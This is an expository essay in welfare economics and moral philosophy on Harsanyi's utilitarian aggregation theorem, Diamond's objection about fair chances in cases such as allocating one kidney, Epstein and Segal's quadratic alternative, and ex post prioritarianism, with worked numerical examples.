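# Fair chances, fair results and dynamic consistency when adding up people's utilities under risk

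## Risk, expected utility and Harsanyi's theorem

Social choice under risk is the part of economics and moral philosophy concerned with ranking options that affect several people and have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a city must rank two flood defences, each of which gives each resident some chance of a dry house and some chance of a ruined one. If the city cares about fairness, it can consider residents' chances before it rains or their situations afterwards. Economists call the first standpoint ex ante and the second ex post.

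Classical welfare economics had little to offer such a city because its founding works left out uncertainty, as Mongin and Pivato recount in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. The economist John Harsanyi introduced it in two papers, published in 1953 and 1955, which drew on the theory of rational gambling that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in the 1940s. Much of the later debate concerns a theorem in the 1955 paper. In it, "society" means whoever ranks the options, whether an official, an institution or a private person thinking about the common good. If society ranks risky options by the same standards of consistency as a rational individual, and adopts its members' preference whenever they all agree, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Because only the total matters, this ranking gives no credit for equal chances or equal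 results.

### Lotteries and utility

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 0.9 probability of a dry house and a 0.1 probability of a flooded one. Harsanyi's theorem is about risk, which to economists means that the probabilities are given, as in roulette. When people have to form their own probabilities, as when betting on a horse race, economists call it "uncertainty".

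Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's ranking of lotteries satisfies a few axioms, numbers can represent it in a particularly simple way. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives four such axioms. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if an apple is at least as good as a pear, and a pear is at least as good as a lemon, then an apple is at least as good as a lemon. Continuity rules out infinitely large differences: if an apple is better than a pear and a pear is better than a lemon, then some gamble between the apple and the lemon is better than the pear, and some other gamble between them is worse.

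The fourth axiom, independence, matters most for what follows. Under this axiom, mixing the same third prospect into two options, with the same probability, does not change which is better. If Ann prefers an apple to a pear, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and nothing to a coin toss between a pear and nothing. The reasoning is that both tosses give her nothing if the coin lands one way, so only what she gets if it lands the other way can matter.

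We can use these axioms to build a scale of utility. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and give the banana utility 1 and the coconut utility 0. Her utility for an apple is the probability p for which she finds the apple exactly as good as a lottery that gives her a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. Suppose this probability is 0.6 for an apple and 0.2 for a pear. If a coin toss decides whether she gets an apple or a pear, independence allows her to replace each fruit with its equivalent lottery, which gives her a banana with probability half of 0.6 plus half of 0.2, or 0.4. The coin toss therefore has utility 0.4, the average of the utilities of the two fruits. By the same substitution, the utility of any lottery is its expected utility, written E[u], which is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Ann prefers whichever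 lottery has the higher expected utility.

The end points of the scale are arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, their expected values still rank her lotteries in the same order. But the relative spacing of her utilities reflects her attitude to gambles. If she prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, her utility for $500 must be more than halfway from her utility for nothing to her utility for $1,000.

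Statewise dominance is a weaker principle than independence. It holds that if one option is at least as good as another in every state of the world, it is at least as good overall. A state of the world is one complete way that chance events could turn out. For example, if the high dyke leaves the city no worse off in either a wet year or a dry one, it is at least as good a choice. Every expected-utility ranking satisfies statewise dominance, and so do many of the rival theories that give up independence. Mongin and Pivato report that decision theorists regard it as compelling.

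Under ex ante Pareto, society ranks one option above another if it gives every person a higher expected utility. If the high dyke raises Ann's expected utility from 25 to 26 and Bob's from 25 to 30, it is the better dyke, however unevenly they may fare when the flood arrives.

### Two orders of operation

A welfare rule is a formula W that turns everyone's utilities into one number for ranking options. Under risk, such a formula leaves something open, since there are two operations to perform, averaging over what chance may do and combining across people, and the rule does not fix which comes first. Take a lottery that turns on a fair coin:

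| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 49 | 25 |
| Bob's utility | 1 | 49 | 25 |

An ex ante rule averages along each row and then combines the two averages. It computes

W(E[u₁], …, E[uₙ]).

An ex post rule combines the numbers in each column, which gives one social value for heads and another for tails, and then averages those. It computes

E[W(u₁, …, uₙ)].

Let W be the sum of the square roots of people's utilities, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less utility. Ex ante, the lottery in the table is worth √25 + √25 = 10. Ex post, heads is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and tails 7 + 7 = 14, for an average of 8. "Maximise the sum of square roots" can therefore mean two different rules, which can lead to different choices.

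With a weighted sum, the two procedures give the same result. The plain sum gives 25 + 25 = 50 along the rows and an average of 2 and 98, again 50, down the columns. The results agree for every lottery because both procedures add the same terms, aᵢ × p(s) × uᵢ(s), one for each person in each state, and the order of addition doesn't affect the total. Here aᵢ is the weight on person i and p(s) is the probability of state s. The results also agree whether people do well in the same states, as Ann and Bob do here, or in different ones.

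An ex ante rule satisfies ex ante Pareto as long as W rises with each person's utility, because the rule depends only on people's expected utilities. An ex post rule satisfies independence and statewise dominance because it ranks by expected utility, with W as society's utility for each outcome. Harsanyi's theorem shows which rules can satisfy all three principles.

### The theorem and its proof

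Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the result in the following form. Suppose that each of n people, and society as well, ranks lotteries in accordance with the expected-utility axioms. Suppose also that Pareto indifference holds: whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Then, for any choice of utility functions u₁, …, uₙ for the people and v for society, there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery,

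E[v] = a₁E[u₁] + … + aₙE[uₙ] + b.

Pareto indifference, the only Pareto condition Harsanyi used in 1955, allows weights to be positive, negative or zero. Positive weights come from a stronger condition, Strong Pareto, which adds that society prefers one lottery to another whenever nobody ranks it lower and somebody ranks it higher. The weights are unique exactly when no person's utility function is a weighted combination of the other people's plus a constant. For instance, if Ann and Bob have identical utilities, weights of 1 and 1 produce the same ranking as weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, adds the converse for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, which is that any social utility of this additive form satisfies Pareto indifference.

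The proof begins with Pareto indifference, which says that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. Everyone is indifferent when both lotteries give each person the same expected utility. So the social value of a lottery depends only on people's expected utilities and has the ex ante form W(E[u₁], …, E[uₙ]) for some function W.

Now toss a coin between two lotteries, p and q. Ann's expected utility from the combined gamble is the average of what p and q offer her, and the same goes for Bob. But society's ranking is an expected utility as well, so the social value of the combined gamble must be the average of the social values of p and q. Write x for the list of expected utilities that p gives people and y for the list that q gives them. Then

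W(½x + ½y) = ½W(x) + ½W(y),

and a biased coin yields the same equation with other probabilities. A function that obeys this for all x and y has no curvature anywhere. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, relies on the algebraic fact that finishes the argument: the only functions that preserve mixtures in this way are weighted sums plus a constant. The square-root formula fails the test, since its value at (25, 25) is 10 while the average of its values at (1, 1) and (49, 49) is 8. As for the signs, if two lotteries differ only in Ann's expected utility, Strong Pareto ranks the one that is better for Ann higher, so her weight has to be positive.

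Gustafsson and Kowalczyk work through the same reasoning with fruit, which makes it easier to see what each premise contributes. Bob, like Ann, likes bananas most and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, as before; let Bob's utility for a strawberry be 0.8. On society's scale, bananas for both count as 1 and coconuts for both as 0. Suppose that a banana for one of them and a coconut for the other counts as 0.5, whichever of them has the banana. How good is it that Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry? Call the answer x, and compare two coin tosses:

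- Together: on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts.
- Apart: on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. In one toss, Ann gets the apple when Bob gets the strawberry, and otherwise both get coconuts. This toss is worth half of x, because the outcome with two coconuts is worth 0. In the other toss, one of them gets a coconut when the other doesn't. If Ann gets the apple and Bob the coconut, the outcome is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, because Ann regards the apple as equal to a 0.6 chance of a banana and Bob has his coconut regardless. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and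 a coconut for Ann is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second toss is therefore worth the average, 0.35, so x is 0.7, which equals 0.5 times Ann's utility plus 0.5 times Bob's.

The fruit version assumes that one can give Ann any fruit while giving Bob any other. Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption, which he didn't state until 1992. The general argument above does not need it, though without it the weights may not be unique.

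### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem depends heavily on at least two of the philosophical assumptions that he described as "almost trivial". One is that everybody uses the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to an agent acting on behalf of several people, its principals. It notes that the premises implicitly assume a set of agreed, "objective" probabilities, and that the theorem fails when people use their own. It also points out that when the probabilities are shared, each principal's weight is the same in every state and under every policy, so the agent may not favour one principal because of what has happened so far.

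The other assumption is that society's own ranking obeys the expected-utility axioms. The familiar case for these axioms concerns an individual, who bears all the gains and losses. Society's gains and losses fall to different people, so it takes a further argument to show that its ranking of lotteries should have the same structure. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that critics have questioned the axioms for society's ranking in particular, even where they accept them for personal choices.

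The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the weights. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves the ranking unchanged. The claim that everyone counts equally therefore has no meaning without a way to compare Ann's utilities with Bob's. Harsanyi acknowledged this in 1955. He later proposed choosing the utility functions so that the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that no assumption of the theorem justifies this choice.

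How much room this leaves depends on how varied people's preferences are. Suppose there are three outcomes, and Ann cares only whether the first one happens while Bob cares only whether the second one does. Then every expected-utility ranking of lotteries over the three outcomes can be represented by a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) states this result for any group whose preferences are diverse enough. In such a group, Pareto indifference excludes no expected-utility ranking, so the only restriction is that the weights must be positive.

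Extra premises narrow the choice of weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being, and derive from it a common utility scale on which everyone counts equally. Harsanyi's 1953 paper had reached equal weights differently, by asking what an observer with an equal chance of being anyone would choose. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that the theorem lets the weights change whenever people's utilities do. Mongin answers with a version in which one set of weights applies to all possible utilities. This version requires one more axiom, that the social ranking of two options may depend only on people's utilities for those two.

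Sen also raised a deeper objection, later developed by the economist John Weymark, that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being. They are numbers that fit a person's choices among gambles, and if the person dislikes risk, each extra unit of well-being adds less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of well-being, then five units of well-being each for Ann and Bob have a higher sum of utilities than ten for Ann and none for Bob, although total well-being is the same. On that reading, Harsanyi has derived a rule that favours the worse off, rather than utilitarianism, which adds up well-being itself. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply with a proof that starts from an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of well-being, and supposes that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, well-being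 and utility must then coincide, up to the choice of unit and zero point. Hosoya shows that utilities for gambles similarly coincide with utilities that measure how large an improvement is, but concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms must be much stronger than it looks, because two notions with so little in common should not coincide. Greaves regards the dispute as largely verbal, on the ground that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no exact scale for Harsanyi to get wrong. Whoever is right, the formula is still a sum of expected utilities, and the problem with fairness comes from that formula.

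### Rationality, unanimity and fairness

In the fruit example, one coin toss leaves Ann and Bob with similar utilities whichever way it lands, while the other always leaves one of them much better off than the other person. Someone who cares about equal results has a fairness reason to prefer the first toss. Ex ante Pareto rules out that preference, because each person's own prospects are the same in both tosses.

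A different step of the proof excludes concern for fair chances. When a coin toss decides which of two people does well and which does badly, its value is the average of the values of the two outcomes, with nothing added for each person having had a chance. This follows from treating society's ranking as an expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond attacked this step in 1967 with an example comparing a coin toss with a sure thing.

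Three aims conflict: that society satisfy the axioms of rationality under risk, that it respect preferences that all its members share, and that it be fair. Weighted sums of utilities are the only rules that fully satisfy the first two, and they give no weight to fairness in either chances or results. A decision-maker who wants to reward fair chances and keep ex ante Pareto must give up expected utility for society, usually by dropping the independence axiom. One who wants to reward equal results and keep expected utility must sometimes overrule a preference that everyone affected shares.

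## Fair chances: Diamond's objection

Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally badly, would benefit from it equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use this case to illustrate the objection to Harsanyi that Diamond (1967) raised in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Give whoever gets the kidney utility 1 and the other patient utility 0, and write (1, 0) for the outcome in which Ann gets it. The hospital can give it to Ann outright or toss for it:

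| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Toss a coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |

The expected utilities in each row add up to 1, so the plain sum ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin was strictly better, because it gives the second person "a fair shake". Ex ante Pareto does not rank the options, since Ann has better prospects under one and Bob under the other.

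### Why the axioms imply indifference

The argument for indifference starts from the premise that only utilities matter, so the pair (1, 0) describes an outcome completely. Together with the principle of impartiality from the previous section, this premise implies that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good.

Independence implies that giving the kidney to Ann and tossing a coin for it are equally good. Giving it to Ann is the same as tossing a coin and giving it to her however it lands, so both options contain a half chance of (1, 0). The other half is (1, 0) if Ann gets the kidney for certain and (0, 1) if the coin decides. These two outcomes are equally good, and by independence, mixing the same prospect into both with the same probability cannot change that.

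Statewise dominance leads to the same conclusion without independence. On heads, both options produce (1, 0), and on tails they produce equally good outcomes, so each option is at least as good as the other in every state. Giving up independence is therefore not enough to defend the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that statewise dominance still holds in rank-dependent theories, which let the weight of an outcome depend on its rank among the possible outcomes. A society that ranked its options by such a theory would still be indifferent between the two options.

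Diamond kept the first two premises and rejected the third for society, while accepting it for individuals. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, quote his reason: an individual may care only about how things end up, but society "is also interested in the process of choice". They add that this position is awkward. A general attack on the axiom would undermine the expected utilities that Diamond's own comparison uses, so he needs a reason for rejecting it that applies to groups but not to individuals. The obvious candidate is that society's gains and losses, unlike an individual's, fall to different people. If Ann gambles and loses, nobody else has a complaint against her. If the hospital gives Ann the kidney, Bob can ask what was done for him, and after a fair toss the hospital can answer that he had an equal chance.

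Another response to Diamond's objection is to count unfairness as part of the outcome, so that (1, 0) after a coin toss differs from (1, 0) without one. This response is discussed later, among the ways of keeping to a fair plan.

### Epstein and Segal's repair

If society's ranking need not satisfy independence, it needs some other restriction, or it could favour any lottery at all. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep most of Harsanyi's framework. Individuals still obey expected utility, and society's ranking is still complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies Strong Pareto. They replace independence with two conditions.

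Under mixture symmetry, if two lotteries p and q are equally good for society, then a mixture with probability α of p and 1 − α of q is as good as one with the probabilities swapped. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to get the kidney, then a lottery that gives Ann one chance in three is as good as one that gives her two chances in three. Preferring one of these lotteries would show a bias between people whose claims society has judged equal. The condition is weaker than independence, under which both mixtures would also be as good as p.

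Under randomization preference, if p and q are equally good for society, but one person strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, then an even chance of p or q is strictly better than either. This axiom formalizes Diamond's judgement, and no expected-utility ranking can satisfy it in a case like the kidney example.

Epstein and Segal prove that a ranking meets all these conditions exactly when it can be represented by a quadratic, strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave function W of people's expected utilities. Quadratic means that W is a sum of terms such as u₁², u₁u₂ and u₁, each multiplied by a constant. Strictly quasi-concave means that the average of two different but equally good lists of utilities is better than both.

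Quasi-concavity comes directly from randomization preference, because a fair coin between two lotteries gives everyone the average of their two expected utilities, which is the halfway point. The quadratic form comes from mixture symmetry. As probability shifts gradually from q to p, people's expected utilities move along a straight line, and mixture symmetry requires welfare along that line to be a mirror image about its midpoint. A quadratic function traces a parabola along any straight line, and a parabola with equal heights at its two ends is symmetric about the middle. In symbols, if x and y are the lists of expected utilities from p and q, then for any quadratic W

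W(αx + (1 − α)y) − W((1 − α)x + αy) = (2α − 1)[W(x) − W(y)],

which is zero when p and q are equally good. The converse, that only quadratic functions and rescalings of them will do, is harder. For this, Epstein and Segal rely on a theorem they had proved earlier with the economist Soo Hong Chew.

The sum of square roots from the previous section shows how a different formula can fail. Applied to expected utilities, it ranks the coin above giving Ann the kidney, because the coin scores √½ + √½, or about 1.41, and giving Ann the kidney scores 1. But it ranks (4, 0) and (1, 1) equally, at 2. A lottery with a ¾ chance of (4, 0) and a ¼ chance of (1, 1) scores about 2.30, and swapping the chances lowers the score to about 2.19. A fair coin between the two outcomes scores about 2.29, so the formula ranks the first lottery above the fair coin even though it ranks the outcomes equally.

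For two people whom society treats alike, Epstein and Segal's function can take the form

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1, and u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities. Giving Ann the kidney scores λ. The coin gives each patient ½, which scores λ(¼ + ¼) + ½, or (1 + λ)/2. The coin's advantage is (1 − λ)/2, which is always positive. With λ = ½, the coin scores 0.75 and the outright gift 0.5. A lottery that gives Ann one chance in three scores 0.72, as does one that gives her two chances in three.

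The larger λ is, the less society cares about unequal chances. If λ reached 1, W would become (u₁ + u₂)² and would rank options as the plain sum does. At 0, only the product of the two utilities counts. For values in between, W rewards a high average of expected utilities and penalises their variance across people. This interpretation requires comparable utilities with an agreed zero point, so that it makes sense to call one person twice as well off as another. The plain sum requires only comparable units.

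### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975. One reply, as Segal summarises it in *Randomization and Fairness*, is that lotteries don't create equal allocations. After the coin toss, one patient has a kidney and the other has none, just as they would without it. That is true, but Diamond's claim was about chances. When a good cannot be divided, results are equal only if nobody gets it, so the hospital can share out only an equal chance of getting it. Epstein and Segal say that they do not accept Harsanyi's view and that a coherent theory of social choice does not require it. The two sides disagree about what fairness is, and neither offers much that would persuade the other.

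Some of the reasons people give for lotteries are compatible with Harsanyi's view. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of a seaman, Holmes, who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because this would put people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly because it would guard against "partiality and oppression". Someone who adds up utilities can count protection against partiality as a good effect of lotteries, along with the morale of conscripts who know that the draft was fair. Diamond's objection holds only if equal footing matters in itself, even when the lottery has no further effects.

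A second reply grants that chances might matter but denies that anyone needs to toss a coin. Accidents of birth and personal history have already distributed luck, and Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". *What's Fair is Fair* (2015) gives a modern example of the puzzle. Whether a school system assigns places by coin toss or by skin colour, 500 children will end up in bad schools through no fault of their own, because they were unlucky with the coin or with their skin colour. In a variant from the same piece, each family tossed its coin before the children were born, which makes the coin look more like an inherited trait.

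Epstein and Segal reply that, under their axiom, a toss is better only when society is indifferent between the people at the time. Harsanyi had imagined a policy of randomly redistributing everyone's genes. Before birth, society may be indifferent to who gets which genes, and a random allocation is then best. But nature carries out that allocation, and after birth people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, so a second shuffle would make things worse. The shuffle leaves the plain sum of utilities unchanged, as Sen had noted. Similarly, suppose that transplants were free and safe, and the state could force a randomly chosen healthy person to swap organs with a sick one. Adding up utilities gives no reason to object, but on Epstein and Segal's account the swap lowers welfare because chance has already decided who is healthy.

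They also consider a state that must conscript one of two people, who are identical except that one has green eyes and the other blue. If the state had a rule before they were born that the green-eyed person would serve, the chance that determined their eye color was the draft lottery. If there was no such rule and society is indifferent about which of them serves, it should hold a lottery now. The axioms require some randomization in both cases, but it need not be artificial.

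Epstein and Segal acknowledge that their model does not specify when to start counting or what weights people have at that point. If the count starts before birth, assigning school places by skin colour is as random as tossing a coin, and the model gives no reason to object to it. Most people would conclude that equal probabilities are not enough to make a procedure fair.

Adler and Sanchirico reach a similar conclusion from an example by the economist and philosopher John Broome. An official must allocate an indivisible item to one of two people. One policy gives it to the shorter person, and everyone can see who that is. The other gives it to whoever proves to have less Jewish ancestry, which requires genealogical research and could turn out either way. The second policy equalises expected utilities and the first does not, yet nobody would call the second fairer. Adler and Sanchirico infer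 that fair procedure lies outside welfarism, the view that only people's well-being matters, and so cannot support a formula that takes only expected utilities as its input. This seems right about the formula. But the objection from the kidney case remains, since the hospital's coin has none of the ancestry test's defects and Harsanyi's sum is still the same with or without it. We have to reject either the first premise, that utilities describe an outcome completely, or the claim that equal expected utilities always amount to a fair chance.

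Harsanyi also replies to the idea that a coin spares the hospital a painful choice. In Segal's summary, "You don't have to follow the coin." After the toss, the hospital still has to decide whether to give the winner the kidney, and it is as responsible for that decision as it would have been without a toss. If fairness favoured the first toss, it may seem to favour another. Epstein and Segal answer that the winner gained a claim by winning, and that society's ranking should change to reflect the chance the loser had. Whether it can change in this way without irrationality is the problem of dynamic consistency, covered in later sections.

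### Fairness as an individual preference

Epstein and Segal assume that Ann and Bob care only about their own prospects and that concern for fairness enters through society's ranking. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, proposes putting this concern in the patients' own utilities. People and society then rank procedures for allocating the kidney as well as the allocations themselves. In Karni's example, A's utility from a procedure is √α, where α is the probability that A gets the good, and B's is √(1 − α). The unweighted sum of their utilities is 1 if either is certain to get the good and about 1.41, its maximum, if they toss a fair coin. A planner who adds up utilities therefore tosses the coin.

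Harsanyi's theorem still holds in this setting because it applies to lotteries that determine which procedure society will use. But Karni has to give up the usual rule that only the overall probabilities matter in a lottery with several stages. If the hospital secretly tosses a coin to choose between the procedures "give it to Ann" and "give it to Bob", each patient's overall chance is one half, just as in an open toss, yet Karni has to treat the two cases differently. An example Karni takes from the economist Mark Machina makes this easier to accept. A mother has one ticket to Disney World and two children. She can toss a coin in another room and announce who is going, or toss it in front of them. The chances are the same, but the children might well regard only the open toss as fair.

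Borah (2019), in *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer*, considers a patient, Tom, who would rather have the kidney than see Bob get it, but who prefers a lottery that gives him a 90% chance and Bob a 10% chance to getting the kidney for certain. Expected utility cannot represent this preference, because under it a lottery between two outcomes is never better than the better outcome. Borah gives axioms that separate Tom's attitude to risk from his concern for fair procedure, and shows how to add his utilities to those of people without this concern. Borah's aim is partly to avoid paternalism, because a planner who favours the coin is then acting on values that the patients themselves hold. Laboratory experiments, described in a later section, suggest that some people do share chances in this way.

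Karni suggests a test that separates this account from Epstein and Segal's. Three patients, A, B and C, have equal claims to one kidney, and A must choose between two lotteries. The first gives A, B and C chances of 40%, 60% and 0%, and the second gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. If people care only about their own prospects, A will be indifferent, since A's chance is the same in both. If A prefers the second lottery, the likely reason is that it treats B and C more equally.

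The square-root example is not evidence of fairness by that test, because each person's utility depends only on their own chance. The curve could equally describe someone for whom the first small increase in chance matters most. Bradley and Stefánsson consider this possibility. If a half chance of a kidney is worth more to each patient than half the value of a kidney, a planner who adds up the values of people's prospects will favour the coin even with no concern for fairness. They find that rank-dependent theories of individual risk attitudes deliver this result only with rather ad hoc assumptions about how the planner's attitudes relate to the patients'. They have more success with a theory in which chances are among the things that people and planners can value.

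Any case for the coin that relies on individual preferences depends on what people happen to want. If Ann and Bob are purely selfish and value chances in proportion to their size, the coin again adds nothing to the sum, and Diamond's objection applies in full. A hospital that gave Ann the kidney because she was the director's niece would be treating Bob unfairly whether or not he cared about fair procedures. And if people's attitudes to procedures count, a preference for favouritism would presumably count too. Karni and Borah show how to respect people's sense of justice within a sum, which is worth doing, but Diamond was asking what society owes to people with equal claims.

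### Unequal claims and the price of a chance

Equal claims are the easiest case for a coin. Suppose instead that Bob would gain 1.5 from the kidney and Ann still only 1. Randomization preference does not mention this case, since society is no longer indifferent between the patients. But Epstein and Segal's function still favours a lottery. With λ = ½, the scores are:

| Ann's chance | Expected utilities | W |
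|---|---|---|
| 100% | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| 50% | (0.50, 0.75) | 1.16 |
| 27% | (0.27, 1.09) | 1.23 |
| 0% | (0, 1.5) | 1.13 |

The best option is a weighted lottery in which Ann has a 27% chance and Bob a 73% chance. As Bob's potential gain grows, Ann's chance shrinks, and it reaches zero once his gain is twice hers. In general, the weaker claimant has no chance under this function once the ratio of the larger gain to the smaller reaches 1/λ. If chances were proportional to gains, Ann would have a 40% chance here, and she would keep some chance however large Bob's gain.

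The Netherlands used a weighted lottery for places at medical school, giving applicants with better grades better odds. Of the real lotteries listed in *Why random distribution works*, which include the one for US green cards, it is the only one that did not give everyone an equal chance. One argument for weighting is that a patient with a weaker claim to the kidney still has some claim to it. If the hospital tosses a coin for exact ties and otherwise always picks the patient who would gain more, a trivial difference in expected benefit reduces Ann's chance from a half to zero. But a weighted lottery will sometimes give the kidney to the patient who needs it less, and someone has to set the weights. Segal asks how one would rank patients aged 60 years, 25 years and five days. Part of the appeal of an unweighted coin toss is that the hospital does not have to make such rankings.

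Karni raises a more formal difficulty, which the table illustrates. Society ranks giving the kidney to Bob above giving it to Ann, but prefers a lottery that might give it to Ann to the certainty of giving it to Bob. Moving probability from the better outcome to the worse one has therefore improved the option. Karni regards this as unacceptable once the description of each option includes how fair its procedure is, because a further lottery then cannot add any fairness. Epstein and Segal's framework has no such descriptions, and this pattern is what they set out to allow.

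To see how much total good a fair chance is worth, suppose the claims are equal again, but organising the lottery causes a delay that reduces the benefit of the transplant from 1 to g. The coin now scores g²(1 + λ)/2, while giving the kidney to Ann at once scores λ. With λ = ½, the hospital should accept the delay as long as it reduces the benefit by less than about 18%. With λ = 0.9, the limit is just under 3%. With λ = 0, the hospital should accept any loss short of the whole benefit, because the product of the utilities is zero whenever one patient has no chance.

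How much total utility a planner would give up for a fair chance depends on the formula. Adler and Sanchirico consider a planner who adds two people's expected utilities and subtracts half the difference between them. Giving one person 100 units for certain and the other nothing scores only 50, so this planner would sacrifice up to half the total to give both an equal chance. After the coin toss, the planner would sacrifice more for another toss, and would keep doing so if nothing prevented it.

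Diamond's intuition is harder to defend when tossing the coin reduces the benefit than it is in the original example. There the hospital loses nothing by tossing, so Harsanyi can be indifferent and allow it. Suppose instead that the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth. The outcome is then (0.9, 0) if the coin lands heads and (0, 0.9) if it lands tails. By the hospital's own ranking of outcomes, both are worse than the (1, 0) it could have had for certain. With λ = ½ it tosses anyway, knowing beforehand that the outcome will be worse however the coin lands. Someone who sides with Diamond has to say that Bob's chance was worth the loss, even if he doesn't get the kidney.

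## Equal results and the ex ante Pareto principle

Diamond's coin gives Ann and Bob equal chances of a kidney, but one of them always ends up without it. Suppose the hospital can turn instead to a second donor, who offers two kidneys. Either both are sound or both are useless, with equal probability, and nobody can tell which until after the transplants. If we treat the condition of these kidneys as another coin toss, the hospital has two gambles to compare:

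| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss for one sound kidney | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Transplant two, both sound or both useless | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |

As with the two coin tosses for fruit, each person's chances are the same in both gambles, and only the correlation between their fortunes differs. When they toss for one kidney, exactly one of them gets it, whereas with the second donor's two kidneys, either both get one or neither does. The economist Roger Myerson introduced this kind of comparison in 1981. Someone who cares about equal results prefers the gamble with two kidneys, but the plain sum and every ex ante rule, including Epstein and Segal's, rank the two gambles equally.

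The indifference follows from a principle that David McCarthy calls Anteriority. Alexandrie (2023) states it in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* as the principle that two lotteries are equally good if each person has the same probability of reaching any given level of well-being under both. Anteriority is weaker than ex ante Pareto because it applies only when each person's prospects are the same in both lotteries.

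Some people would rather toss a coin for the one kidney, because that is sure to save someone, while the two kidneys may save nobody. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, thinks that this "catastrophe avoidance" appeals to us only because a catastrophe for one generation threatens the next. That reason no longer applies if the calculation already covers everyone affected, including future people. This explanation seems incomplete, because one can want at least one of two patients to live without thinking about later generations.

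### Ex post prioritarianism

A prioritarian rule applies a function f to each person's utility and adds up the results. The function is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so it always rises but ever more slowly, and a given gain counts for more the worse off the person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) retells the example with which the philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the view in 1991. A parent can move to the city, where a healthy child will have utility 20 and a sick one 10, or to the suburbs, where they will have 25 and 9. The plain sum is higher in the suburbs, at 34 against 30, and so is the sum of square roots, at 8 against 7.63. With a more sharply curved function, such as f(u) = −1/u, the total is slightly higher in the city, at −0.150 against −0.151. Prioritarianism is therefore a family of rules that differ in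 how much priority they give to the worse off.

Ex post prioritarianism ranks risky options by the expected value of such a sum:

E[f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ)].

This rule ranks the hospital's two gambles equally. With the square root, tossing a coin for one kidney scores 1 however it lands, and gambling on transplanting two scores 2 or 0, which averages 1. The scores match because the formula adds one term for each person, and each term depends only on that person's own chances, which are the same in both gambles. The rule does reward equal results in another way, since a certain ½ for each patient scores 1.41, more than either gamble.

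Its best-known problem can arise with only one person. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, compares a certain utility of 1 with a gamble that has a slightly higher expectation. Suppose Ann, the only person affected, can have 1 for certain or an even chance of 1.6 or 0.5. The gamble gives her an expected utility of 1.05. But its expected square root is half of 1.26 plus half of 0.71, or 0.99, while the square root of the certain utility is 1, so the rule ranks the certain option higher. This violates ex ante Pareto because the gamble gives Ann better prospects.

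A gentler curve would accept this particular gamble but not every gamble like it. If f is strictly concave, the drop from 1 to 1 − δ costs more than the rise from 1 to 1 + δ adds. Because the difference is strict, it survives if we add a small enough bonus ε to the winning result:

f(1) − f(1 − δ) > f(1 + δ + ε) − f(1).

Rearranging the terms shows that f(1) is greater than the average of f(1 + δ + ε) and f(1 − δ), so the rule ranks a certain utility of 1 above the gamble, even though the gamble's expected utility is higher, at 1 + ε/2. In Ann's case δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1.

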